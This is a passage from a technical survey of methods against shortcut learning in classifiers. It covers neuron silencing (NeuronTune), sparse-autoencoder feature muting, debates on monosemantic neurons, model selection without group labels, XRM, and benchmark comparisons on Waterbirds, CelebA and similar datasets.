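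If the sample weights matter most, the performance of BISE without bias labels should depend mainly on how accurately it guesses which samples conflict with the bias. To make these guesses, De Moura Matos and colleagues train a second model for one epoch and use its predicted class as the bias label. A sample counts as conflicting if this model misclassifies it, much as in JTT. On CelebA, unbiased accuracy rose from 76.5% to 87.5%, about two points below the result with true labels. The average covers only the three best runs, so a typical run would probably do worse.

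On Biased MNIST at 99%, the version without labels reached 95.8%, almost the same as the version with labels. This is an easy case, because after one epoch the second model's predictions closely follow the background colour. When the researchers used the true bias labels but randomly changed some of them, BISE still improved on the original network at every noise level they tried, though sometimes only slightly.

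Fine-tuning helps most when pruning alone recovers little accuracy. On Biased MNIST at an alignment rate of 99.9%, the original network was at chance (10.0%), and the BISE subnetwork, using true bias labels, reached 15.7%. Fine-tuning that subnetwork with the reweighted loss raised accuracy to 60.5%. Most of the improvement over the original network came from learning new weights, so it is not evidence that the original network already contained a good subnetwork.

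## Finding and silencing single biased neurons

NeuronTune uses one statistic per neuron to select which neurons to switch off, which avoids the training run needed to learn a mask. It then refits the last layer. A neuron here is one dimension of the feature vector that enters the last layer. Setting a feature to zero has the same effect as fixing its output weights at zero, so NeuronTune is a form of last-layer retraining that excludes some features.

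### How NeuronTune scores a neuron

The method looks for neurons that are more active when the network is wrong than when it is right:

1. Train a network with ERM.
2. Run it on held-out samples, normally the validation set. Record the size of each neuron's activation, ignoring its sign, and whether the prediction was correct.
3. For each class $y$ and neuron $i$, calculate the score

$$\delta_i^y = \text{median}(\text{activations on misclassified samples}) - \text{median}(\text{activations on correct samples})$$

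4. Set a neuron to zero if its score is positive for at least one class.
5. Refit the last layer on class-balanced batches of the training data.

NeuronTune repeats the scoring and refitting, and selects one of the resulting models without using group labels.

As an example, take a bird classifier with three neurons. The shape neuron has positive values for waterbirds and negative ones for landbirds. The water neuron responds to a water background, and the feet neuron responds to webbed feet. If five misclassified landbirds have water activations of 0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.3, their median is 0.9. With a median of 0.1 for the correctly classified landbirds, the water neuron's score for this class is 0.8. The table gives the medians for misclassified and correct samples, followed by the score:

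| Neuron | Landbirds: wrong, right | Score | Waterbirds: wrong, right | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.6, 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.7, 1.1 | −0.4 | kept |
| Water | 0.9, 0.1 | +0.8 | 0.2, 1.0 | −0.8 | silenced |
| Feet | 0.3, 0.1 | +0.2 | 0.6, 0.9 | −0.3 | silenced |

The water neuron would look like a core feature if only waterbirds were considered, because it is active on the waterbirds that the network classifies correctly. The landbirds reveal that it is biased. But the same rule also silences the useful feet neuron, because the network tends to mistake a landbird for a waterbird when this neuron is slightly active. *NeuronTune* defends the rule by arguing that, if the task is well defined, a neuron that is biased for one class can't be a core feature for another. This seems doubtful for neurons that are normally active for only one class. With the threshold at zero, even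 a tiny difference between the medians is enough to silence a neuron.

The paper also tests the rule on artificial data with a core feature, a shortcut feature and a noise feature. A linear classifier reached 95.4% average accuracy on the training data but 66.2% on the worst group. Silencing the shortcut and noise features and then refitting the classifier clearly raised worst-group accuracy on both training and test data.

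### The linear theory

*NeuronTune* supports the score with a linear model in which the label is a number:

$$y = \beta^\top x_{\text{core}} + \varepsilon_{\text{core}} \qquad\qquad x_{\text{spu}} = \pm\gamma y + \varepsilon_{\text{spu}}$$

The vectors $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are unit vectors. The sign is positive with probability $p$ (the alignment rate) and negative for conflicting samples. The theory assumes that the variance of the core noise, $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$, is much larger than that of the shortcut noise, $\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$, so the shortcut is the cleaner signal. Each neuron $i$ is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights $w_{\text{core},i}$ and $w_{\text{spu},i}$, and the last layer adds up the neurons.

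For an alignment rate close to 100%, ordinary training gives the core feature a total weight of about $1-z$ and the shortcut a total weight of about $z$, where

$$z = \frac{2p-1}{1+r} \qquad\qquad r = \frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2}$$

If $p = 0.95$ and the core noise has ten times the variance of the shortcut noise, the weights are 0.18 for the core feature and 0.82 for the shortcut, compared with 1 and 0 in an unbiased model. On a typical conflicting sample, the shortcut has the opposite sign to the label, so the output is $0.18 - 0.82 = -0.64$ times the correct value and has the wrong sign.

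The score follows from the same reasoning. Among samples with the label $\mu > 0$, most correct predictions are on aligned samples and most errors are on conflicting ones. The core feature contributes about equally to a neuron's activation in both cases, but the shortcut's contribution changes sign. Subtracting the medians therefore leaves

$$\delta_i^y \approx -2\mu\,\gamma^\top w_{\text{spu},i}$$

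The proof requires an alignment rate above 75%, because otherwise the model would classify a typical conflicting sample correctly. The error-based methods depend on a similar condition. The formula covers only one class. Its sign is reversed for the label $-\mu$, so combining the classes would silence every neuron with any weight on the shortcut. The implementation avoids this conflict by ignoring the sign of the activations, but the theorem doesn't cover that version.

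Refitting the last layer leaves the total weight on the shortcut unchanged, because the training data still contain the same correlation and the remaining neurons can restore the weight of 0.82. According to the theory, last-layer retraining brings this weight to zero only if the retraining data have an alignment rate of 50%.

Any improvement must therefore come from the core feature. In the paper's derivation, the weight of this feature rises from $1-z$ to about $z$, or from 0.18 to 0.82 in the example. The two features would then cancel on a typical conflicting sample, which would put the sample on the decision boundary rather than on the correct side.

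Even this result depends on the hard-to-accept assumption that every neuron has about the same weight on the core feature as on the shortcut, $\beta^\top w_{\text{core},i} \approx \gamma^\top w_{\text{spu},i}$. *NeuronTune* calls this mild because a biased model has learned to associate the two features. But the total weights are sums over the neurons, so the original model would also have roughly equal totals, not 0.18 and 0.82. The theorem therefore supports the method only weakly, and the experiments are better evidence.

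### Results and ablations

The table compares NeuronTune with BAM, the bias amplification method, when neither uses group labels for tuning, and with DFR, which refits the last layer using group labels from the validation set:

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% |
| BAM | 89.1% | 80.1% | 70.8% |
| NeuronTune | 92.2% | 83.1% | 72.1% |
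| NeuronTune, refitted on half of the validation set | 92.5% | 87.3% | 72.5% |
| DFR | 92.4% | 87.0% | 70.8% |

NeuronTune uses no group labels, yet it nearly matches DFR on Waterbirds and outperforms it on MultiNLI. Its average accuracy is lower than ERM's by 2.9 points on Waterbirds, 3.6 on CelebA and 1.3 on MultiNLI.

The method also improved accuracy on data with no defined groups. *NeuronTune* trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-9, which contains photographs in nine broad classes, and tested it on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen to be hard for image networks. Accuracy on ImageNet-A was 24.9% with ERM, 36.0% with the biased committee and 37.3% with NeuronTune.

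The ablations vary the data used for scoring and refitting, and whether the method silences any neurons:

| Scoring data | Refitting data | Silencing | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Training | yes | 78.0% | 58.5% | 42.0% | 80.0% |
| Validation | Training | yes | 92.2% | 83.1% | 72.1% | 82.4% |
| – | Training | no | 82.7% | 53.9% | 63.4% | 81.5% |
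| Half of validation | Other half | yes | 92.5% | 87.3% | 72.5% | 82.7% |

Silencing adds almost 10 points on Waterbirds and 29 on CelebA, but less than one on CivilComments, where class-balanced refitting accounts for nearly all of the result.

Choosing the neurons from training data works badly, and on Waterbirds and MultiNLI it's worse than silencing none. The likely reason is again memorization, which leaves few informative errors in the training data.

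Partial silencing doesn't help either. On CelebA, with half of the validation set used for refitting, multiplying the selected neurons by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 gave worst-group accuracies between 71% and 73%. Leaving them unchanged gave 73.0%, and setting them to zero gave 87.3%. This is probably because refitting can undo any partial reduction but can't restore a neuron set to zero. For example, if an activation shrinks to a fifth, a weight five times as large restores its contribution.

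In the same experiment without silencing, refitting on held-out data instead of training data raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 53.9% to 73.0%.

### Memorization in a few neurons

NeuronTune looks for neurons that harm the rare groups, whereas You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *The Silent Majority*, looked for neurons that those groups depend on. They observed that accuracy drops much more from training to test data for rare groups than for common ones, and hypothesized that the network memorizes rare samples in a small number of neurons, which doesn't help it classify new images.

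In one study, researchers trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and ranked its neurons by the size of their weights or by the gradient of one group's loss. A neuron here is a channel in any convolutional layer, not just a feature before the output. The researchers set the top one, two or three neurons to zero and measured how training accuracy changed. The largest change was 11.96 percentage points for a rare group and 2.15 points for a common one. Replacing the neurons' weights with small random values had a similar effect, while adding noise to the existing weights had a smaller one. Silencing the top-ranked neurons within a single layer also affected the rare groups more, both in several early layers and near the output.

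These numbers show that rare groups are more sensitive, but not that the neurons store memorized samples. The change of 11.96 points is 22 of the 184 landbirds on water. A change of 2.15 points in a common group would be about 23 waterbirds on water or 75 landbirds on land, so at least as many images changed there. The network also classified only 47.8% of the landbirds on water correctly before the intervention. It had evidently not memorized most of that group, and many of these images may have been close to the decision boundary, where a small disturbance can change the prediction. You and colleagues also define the change as an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell.

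They also used these neurons in a debiasing method that needs no group labels for training:

1. Train a network with ERM for 40 epochs.
2. At the start of each further epoch, copy it and remove the 0.01% of neurons with the largest weights or gradients from the copy. For the gradients, use training samples with a high loss.
3. Continue training the original network with a contrastive loss, which moves its features for an image towards the copy's features for another version of the same image. Add a squared-error loss on the class labels.

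The final network keeps all its neurons. The aim is to stop it from relying on a few of them for the difficult samples. The table shows worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50 and for ViT-Small, an image network with a different architecture:

| Neurons removed from the copy | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-Small | CelebA, ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM only) | 64.0% | 47.0% | 52.7% | 47.2% |
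| Largest gradients | 77.3% | 57.8% | 69.6% | 56.7% |
| Largest weights | 80.9% | 55.6% | 76.5% | 52.8% |

The improvements are consistent, but the CelebA results are far below NeuronTune's 83.1%. The method is also sensitive to its settings. On Waterbirds, starting the second stage at epoch 30 instead of 40 reduced worst-group accuracy from 80.9% to 65.9%. Stopping that stage after 10 epochs instead of 20 gave 55.0%, which is worse than ERM. Removing the 10% of neurons with the largest gradients reduced worst-group accuracy to 0.04%.

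You et al. interpret the gains as support for the memorization hypothesis. But they compare only pruning levels from 0.01% to 10%, without an unpruned copy, so the contrastive loss or the squared-error loss could account for part of the gain.

### Muting features instead of neurons

An old objection to silencing neurons is that many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. If one neuron encodes both a bird's beak and the water behind the bird, silencing it removes both. The best-known example is a neuron in an early image network, InceptionV1, that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts stores the additional ones as combinations of neurons.

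A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate such mixtures. It is a small network that translates the feature vector into a larger set of new features, with only a few active at a time, and then reconstructs the original vector from them. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), use one to remove a known shortcut:

1. Train the autoencoder on the classifier's last-layer features.
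2. Take a few images with labels for the shortcut and calculate how strongly each new feature correlates with its presence.
3. Set the 1% of features with the highest correlations to zero, reconstruct the feature vector and pass it to the unchanged output layer.

Unlike NeuronTune, the method doesn't retrain any part of the classifier, but the developer must know the shortcut and label some examples of it. The table shows worst-group accuracy with 25 labeled images per group. ISIC is the set of skin images with colored patches.

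| Method | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, AlexNet | ISIC, ResNet-50 | ISIC, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 67.9% | 20.2% | 33.5% | 38.6% |
| DFR | 78.4% | 58.4% | 20.6% | 47.0% |
| Muting autoencoder features | 83.3% | 41.2% | 74.9% | 52.8% |

Muting needs very few labels on ResNet-50. On ISIC, DFR needs 200 labeled images per group to reach 73.0%, close to muting's 74.8%. On Waterbirds, muting still reaches 81.8% when the labeled images come from only one of the two classes, so the developer doesn't need examples of every group. On AlexNet, an older image network, muting does much worse than DFR on Waterbirds.

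Accuracy stayed about the same until Ahsan and colleagues had muted more than 70% of the features. They see this as evidence that the method reliably separates the shortcut from the core feature. But it also means the classifier can do without most of the autoencoder's features, so if accuracy doesn't drop when one is muted, that is weak evidence that the feature encoded only the background.

Ahsan and colleagues argue that silencing the network's own neurons would reduce accuracy catastrophically. NeuronTune silences such neurons and still improves worst-group accuracy, perhaps because the output layer can adapt afterwards.

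### Does a neuron carry one concept?

Evidence from 2026 has weakened the objection that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers misread the standard examples, and that the late layers of InceptionV1 looked incoherent because of problems with its architecture and weak tools for studying it. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, Cammarata found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. A neuron that seemed to mix cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

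In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that begin to detect neighboring concepts. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" later detected "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis, and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count. In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch.

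Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined both what activates a language model's neurons and what those neurons add to its output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron can still make the same contribution in unrelated contexts. For example, one neuron adds the name "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

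Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found neurons to be sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly.

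It's less clear that this helps with debiasing. Most of the evidence concerns *hidden* neurons in the feed-forward blocks (MLPs) of language models, while NeuronTune silences dimensions of the final representation. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects mixing in the shared representation that the blocks read from and write to (the "residual stream"), but not in the hidden neurons. In image networks, how well single neurons capture features may depend on the architecture. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that single neurons describe AlexNet's features poorly, because the network spreads its representations over many neurons.

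A shortcut can also be spread over many neurons, even if each one is easy to understand. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a language model must keep for each token (a word or part of a word) so that its loss rises by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Silencing a handful of neurons may therefore leave most of a shortcut in place.

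The last problem is that a neuron that represents a single concept can still encode the shortcut. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers use several tests for a single meaning, such as a short description or a single causal role, and that a neuron can pass one and fail another. A neuron that responds to ducks on lakes has a short, coherent description, but it combines the core feature with the shortcut. A network is likely to learn such neurons when the two usually appear together in its training data.

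### When silencing increases the bias

A neuron can be closely connected to a bias and still be the wrong one to silence. Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, compared a language model's activations on pairs of prompts that differ in one demographic word, such as "Christian" and "Muslim" in a sentence about a job applicant. A neuron's score is the average size of the difference:

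$$\text{score}_i = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \left|\bar a_{i,p}^{(1)} - \bar a_{i,p}^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $P$ is the set of prompt pairs, and $\bar a^{(1)}$ and $\bar a^{(2)}$ are the neuron's mean activations on the two prompts. The method needs no training, but the developer has to name the attribute in advance.

In three models with up to 3 billion parameters, the final layer always had the highest average score. Martra and colleagues then silenced between 1 and 40 neurons and measured bias with multiple-choice questions that invite a stereotyped answer. In Llama-3.2-1B, silencing up to 40 neurons preserved an average of 99.49% of the model's performance on general tests. But silencing more neurons could change the direction of the overall bias instead of steadily reducing it, and the bias became stronger in some of the generated texts.

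This happens because the score is an absolute value, which ignores the direction of a neuron's push. Suppose three neurons push an answer towards a stereotype by 2, 2 and −3 units, and each neuron's score equals the size of its push. The third neuron, which counteracts the stereotype, has the highest score, and silencing it raises the total push from 1 to 4. Martra and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work by Voria and colleagues on BERT, which selected only neurons that pushed towards the stereotyped answer. Silencing those neurons consistently made the model less confident in that answer.

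NeuronTune's score has a related weakness because it measures whether a neuron is more active on errors, but not which class the neuron supports. A neuron that responds to waterbirds on land and correctly supports "waterbird" could be most active on images that the network still misclassifies. NeuronTune would then silence it, even though it helped counteract the shortcut.

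## Tuning without group labels and independent comparisons

Many methods that train without group labels still use them to choose settings, such as the number of training epochs or JTT's upweighting factor. Liu and colleagues measured the effect by tuning three methods twice, once for worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels, and once for average accuracy, which doesn't. The table shows the resulting worst-group accuracy on test data:

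| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When tuned for average accuracy, all three methods do worse than ordinary training (ERM) tuned for the worst group, which reached worst-group accuracies of 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. Tuning for average accuracy typically selected weaker penalties and longer training, which is when sample weights lose most of their effect. JTT becomes ERM when its upweighting factor is 1, so in principle it should never do worse than ERM, but this holds only if the tuning criterion selects the better model.

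A small number of group labels may be enough. On CelebA, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 81.1% with a fifth or a tenth of the validation set and 82.2% with a twentieth. On Waterbirds, it was 84.0% with a fifth, 86.9% with a tenth and 76.0% with a twentieth. (The caption in the JTT paper places this last drop on CelebA, but the figures show it on Waterbirds.)

Five percent of the Waterbirds validation set is about 60 images, roughly 7 of them waterbirds on land, so one image changes that group's accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Ten percent is 119 images, with about 13 waterbirds on land. If the validation set were as skewed as the training data, those 119 images would include only one or two waterbirds on land. Tuning on Waterbirds therefore needs few group labels partly because its validation set is unusually balanced.

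### Group information in the validation set

The balance of the validation set also helps methods that never use the group labels. Suppose a new setting raises accuracy on waterbirds on land by 10 points. Half of the waterbirds in the validation set are on land, so accuracy on the waterbird class rises by 5 points. With the training proportions, where 5% of waterbirds are on land, it would rise by half a point, which is easy to miss.

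Methods that fit part of the model on validation data can benefit from it more directly. NeuronTune did much worse on Waterbirds when it scored neurons on training data instead, which may be due partly to memorization and partly to losing the validation set's balanced backgrounds.

Choosing among the masks that a pruning method produces is another form of tuning. It accounts for more than half of BISE's improvement on CivilComments, where the selected mask scored 80.4% and the mask from the last training step scored 67.9%.

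Even the range of settings that researchers search can contain information about the dataset. For the identification model in JTT, Liu and colleagues tried 40, 50 and 60 epochs on Waterbirds but only one or two on the other datasets, which they explain by Waterbirds' small size. When they varied the number of epochs from 20 to 100, worst-group accuracy was high only between 40 and 60. A developer with a new dataset would have to find the right range without being able to measure worst-group accuracy.

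### Selection rules that need only class labels

Without group labels, a developer can still measure accuracy separately for each class. BAM, the bias amplification method of Li, Liu and Hu, selects the model with the smallest average difference between class accuracies. For $C$ classes, this is

$$\text{ClassDiff} = \frac{2}{C(C-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\text{Acc}_i-\text{Acc}_j\right|$$

A shortcut often hurts one class more than another, so models can be tuned without group labels by comparing accuracy across classes. Maximizing the accuracy of the worst class is better than minimizing the difference in accuracy between classes, which would rank a model that gets 60% on both classes above one that gets 95% and 90%.

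Yang and colleagues compared several such rules for deciding when to stop training. For many methods on six datasets, they measured how much worst-group accuracy each rule lost relative to the best possible stopping point:

| Rule | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | Average over six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 5.0 points | 0.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Smallest class-accuracy difference | 6.1 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
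| Highest average of the class accuracies | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 15.0 |

All three class-based rules work far better than selecting by overall accuracy. In a broader comparison that also required choosing the other settings, Yang and colleagues found that selecting by worst-class accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lost less than 2 points on average.

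This rule works surprisingly well given how little the rarest group contributes to its class's accuracy. In the CelebA training set, blond men are 5.7% of blond people. If the validation set is similar, raising accuracy on blond men from 47% to 80% raises accuracy on the whole blond class by less than 2 points. The rule probably works because settings that help blond women, who are also a minority in the dataset, tend to help blond men too. It should be less reliable when the classes are balanced and the shortcut affects only a small part of each.

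Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence for this in *Discovering Environments with XRM*. They tuned ERM once with group labels and once with class labels instead. Without group labels, ERM did equally well on Waterbirds and 0.8 points worse on CelebA, but 4.1 points worse on MultiNLI, whose classes are balanced. It also did 6.8 points worse on CivilComments, which has a strong class imbalance, so class balance can't be the whole explanation.

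NeuronTune has its own criterion, the spuriousness fitness score. It adds up the sizes of the neuron scores, which compare activations on wrong and right predictions, over all neurons and classes:

$$\text{SFit} = \sum_{y}\sum_{i}\left|\delta_i^y\right|$$

The score measures how differently the network represents the samples it gets wrong. It does not directly show which groups those samples belong to, and a network can make systematic errors for reasons other than a shortcut. The score also depends on the same validation set as the rest of the method, so its success on Waterbirds may not carry over when that set is skewed.

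### Cross-risk minimization

A more ambitious solution is to infer the groups in the validation set as well as in the training set. Cross-risk minimization (XRM), the method of Pezeshki and colleagues, does this with two networks and a selection rule of its own:

1. Split the training samples at random into two halves, and train one network on each.
2. At every training step, also pass each sample through the network that doesn't train on it. If that network predicts another class, replace the sample's label with the prediction, with a probability that depends on the network's confidence.
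3. Repeat this with different settings, and keep the pair of networks that ends with the most changed labels.
4. Compare both networks' predictions with the original labels. Put a sample in one environment if both networks are right and in the other if at least one is wrong.
5. Combine the class labels with these two environments to form groups, and train and tune group DRO with them.

If the predicted class has probability $p$ and there are $C$ classes, the probability of replacing the label is

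$$\left(p-\frac{1}{C}\right)\frac{C}{C-1}$$

With two classes, a prediction at 95% confidence has a 0.9 probability of replacing the label, and one at 55% confidence has a 0.1 probability. An untrained network's confidence is close to 50%, so it changes almost no labels.

XRM's label replacement makes its two networks more biased. An ordinary model correctly classifies about 62% of the worst group on Waterbirds, so those samples would end up in the same environment as the bias-aligned ones. When one XRM network confidently mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird, the image is relabeled "landbird" in the other network's training data. This strengthens the shortcut in the second network, which then changes more labels for the first. BAM's adjustable vectors serve a similar purpose, but XRM also has the advantage of evaluating each sample with a network that hasn't trained on it.

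On Waterbirds, pairs of networks that changed more labels led to higher worst-group accuracy in the final model, which supports the selection rule in step 3. The rule needs no group labels, but it rewards any confident error on unseen samples. Pezeshki and colleagues note that an earlier method uses much the same signal to find wrong labels. On noisy data, XRM could therefore select the networks that disagree with the largest number of wrong labels.

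The table gives the worst-group accuracy of group DRO with three sources of groups for training and tuning:

| Groups | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes only | 67.3% | 68.4% | 68.6% | 66.6% | 9.9% |
| XRM | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% | 69.7% |
| Human labels | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 10.1% |

On the first four datasets, XRM averages 80.4% and human labels 80.5%. XRM's large lead in the paper's overall average comes from one dataset, Colored MNIST. That result is less impressive than it looks, because the human labels there only separate two parts of the data with different correlations between colour and label, whereas XRM separates the digits with the rarer colours.

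XRM's groups don't work equally well with every training method. When Pezeshki and colleagues cut all groups down to the size of the smallest instead of using group DRO, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 44.6% with XRM's groups and 71.1% with human labels. On MultiNLI, XRM's groups did better, with 72.0% compared to 52.4% for human labels.

They also applied XRM to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with no group labels. The planes that both networks recognized were mostly in blue skies and the deer in green landscapes, while the misclassified ones were less typical. In at least this case, XRM found a plausible shortcut that nobody had put into the data.

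But XRM assumes that the feature a network learns first is the wrong one. In a version of Colored MNIST where colour was the intended feature, XRM with group DRO scored 40%, while ERM scored 75%.

Average accuracies aren't always comparable across papers. Pezeshki and colleagues list one ERM model with 83.5% average accuracy on Waterbirds and another, from the JTT paper by Liu and colleagues, with 97.3%. The second figure can't be a plain average over the balanced test set, because the group accuracies that the JTT paper reports for ERM would average about 86% there. Weighting those accuracies by the group sizes in the training data gives 97.3%. The gap between the two models is therefore mostly due to how the researchers calculated the average.

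### Simple balancing as a competitor

Researchers usually compare a new method with older ones that they tuned less carefully or whose results they copied from other papers. Idrissi and colleagues instead gave every method 50 random combinations of settings and ran each combination five times. Besides ERM, JTT and group DRO, they tested four ways of balancing the data. Two draw samples so that classes or groups appear equally often, and two permanently discard samples until all classes or groups are the same size.

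The table shows worst-group accuracy with tuning on group labels. The last column gives the average when average validation accuracy selects the model instead:

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average without group labels for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| JTT | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% | 54.4% |
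| Class-balanced sampling | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Discarding down to equal classes | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Group-balanced sampling | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Discarding down to equal groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 65.6% |

JTT is only 0.6 points better than ERM on average, and class-balanced sampling is 2.1 points better than JTT. Class-balanced sampling also takes about half as long per epoch as JTT and has two fewer settings. On CivilComments, the two perform about equally, which fits the earlier finding that JTT's error set there consists mostly of toxic comments. The four methods that don't use group labels in training did not differ significantly in a statistical test, except for the poor result of discarding samples on CivilComments.

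These figures may be unfair to JTT. It has six settings and the simplest methods have four, so 50 random combinations cover its possibilities less thoroughly. Its CelebA score also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points. Still, a developer with limited time would face the same difficulty.

Group labels helped more in tuning than in training. ERM tuned with group labels averaged 73.5%, while group DRO, which had a group label for every training sample but was tuned for average accuracy, reached 65.6%. Much of the apparent progress in training methods could therefore come from better tuning.

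Discarding samples can help or hurt, depending on the labels available. With group labels, it removes the correlation permanently. Idrissi and colleagues found that without strong penalties or early stopping, discarding samples lost only 1.5 points, while group-balanced sampling lost 12. With class labels alone, it can discard the samples that matter most. On Waterbirds, it removes about 70% of the landbirds, leaving around 56 of the 184 on water.

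Simple balancing performs much worse than group DRO on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the shortcut there affects too few sentence pairs to justify such a drastic correction. Group DRO can upweight high-loss groups without forcing all groups to be equal.

### Twelve datasets without any group labels

The benchmark of Yang and colleagues is broader, and its hardest setting removes group labels from both training and tuning. For each method, they ran 16 random trials, chose the hyperparameters with the best worst-class accuracy, and repeated that configuration with three random seeds. Methods that need group labels used class labels instead. The table shows worst-group accuracy for some of the methods. Classifier retraining refits only the last layer, using class-balanced data.

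| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | CheXpert | Average over 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 41.7% | 59.9% |
| LfF | 75.0% | 53.0% | 57.3% | 42.2% | 13.7% | 52.9% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 65.1% | 51.0% | 60.4% | 60.1% |
| Class reweighting | 71.9% | 69.6% | 64.2% | 59.3% | 73.7% | 63.6% |
| Classifier retraining | 76.3% | 69.6% | 65.4% | 67.8% | 74.6% | 66.1% |
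| DFR with classes as groups | 89.0% | 73.7% | 63.8% | 64.4% | 75.8% | 66.2% |

On average, JTT is no better than ERM and LfF is clearly worse. Both are below ERM on CelebA, where they gained about 30 points in the JTT paper. The missing group labels may not be the only reason, since worst-class selection lowered scores by less than 2 points on average across all methods. JTT and LfF may be more sensitive than most methods, or 16 random trials may be too few to find settings that work for them.

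DFR's 89.0% on Waterbirds is almost 13 points above classifier retraining, although both refit the last layer with balanced classes. If the benchmark takes the data for DFR's refit from the validation set, as the original DFR does, balancing the classes on Waterbirds also balances the groups. The two methods are much closer on the other datasets.

The results on three medical datasets vary, but none gives a reason to prefer JTT or LfF to simply balancing the classes. On the CheXpert X-rays, JTT improves on ERM by almost 19 points and class reweighting by 32. On MIMIC-CXR, another X-ray collection, ERM reaches 68.6%, JTT 64.9% and LfF 62.2%. For predicting death from clinical notes, LfF, JTT and class reweighting all reach about 84%, compared with 80.4% for ERM.

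Yang and colleagues found consistent gains over ERM only for spurious correlations and class imbalance. They found little improvement on datasets where some attribute values were merely rare, and none where the test data contained attribute values missing from training.

They also found that higher worst-group accuracy often came with lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. For example, a model that predicts "ill" more readily will miss fewer patients in a rare group, but a larger share of the people it labels ill will be healthy. A method with higher worst-group accuracy could therefore be worse for a medical test in which false alarms are a serious problem.

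### Why LfF scores 77% and 34% on CelebA

Published worst-group accuracies for LfF on the same task, recognizing blond hair in CelebA, differ by more than 50 points:

| Study | Version of LfF | How the researchers chose settings | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Original code, ResNet-50 | Worst-group validation accuracy | 77.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | Benchmark version | Worst-class validation accuracy | 53.0% |
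| Seo and colleagues | Original method, ResNet-18 | Fixed settings, 100 epochs | 34.23% |
| Seo and colleagues | Last layer only, ResNet-18 | Fixed settings, 100 epochs for the base network | 57.96% |
| Liu and colleagues | Original code, ResNet-50 | Average validation accuracy | 24.4% |

Seo and colleagues attribute their low score to the LfF code, which they say freezes the feature extractor and trains only the final classification layer. Their alternative version first trains an ordinary network for 100 epochs and then applies LfF to the last layer, which raises the score to 57.96%.

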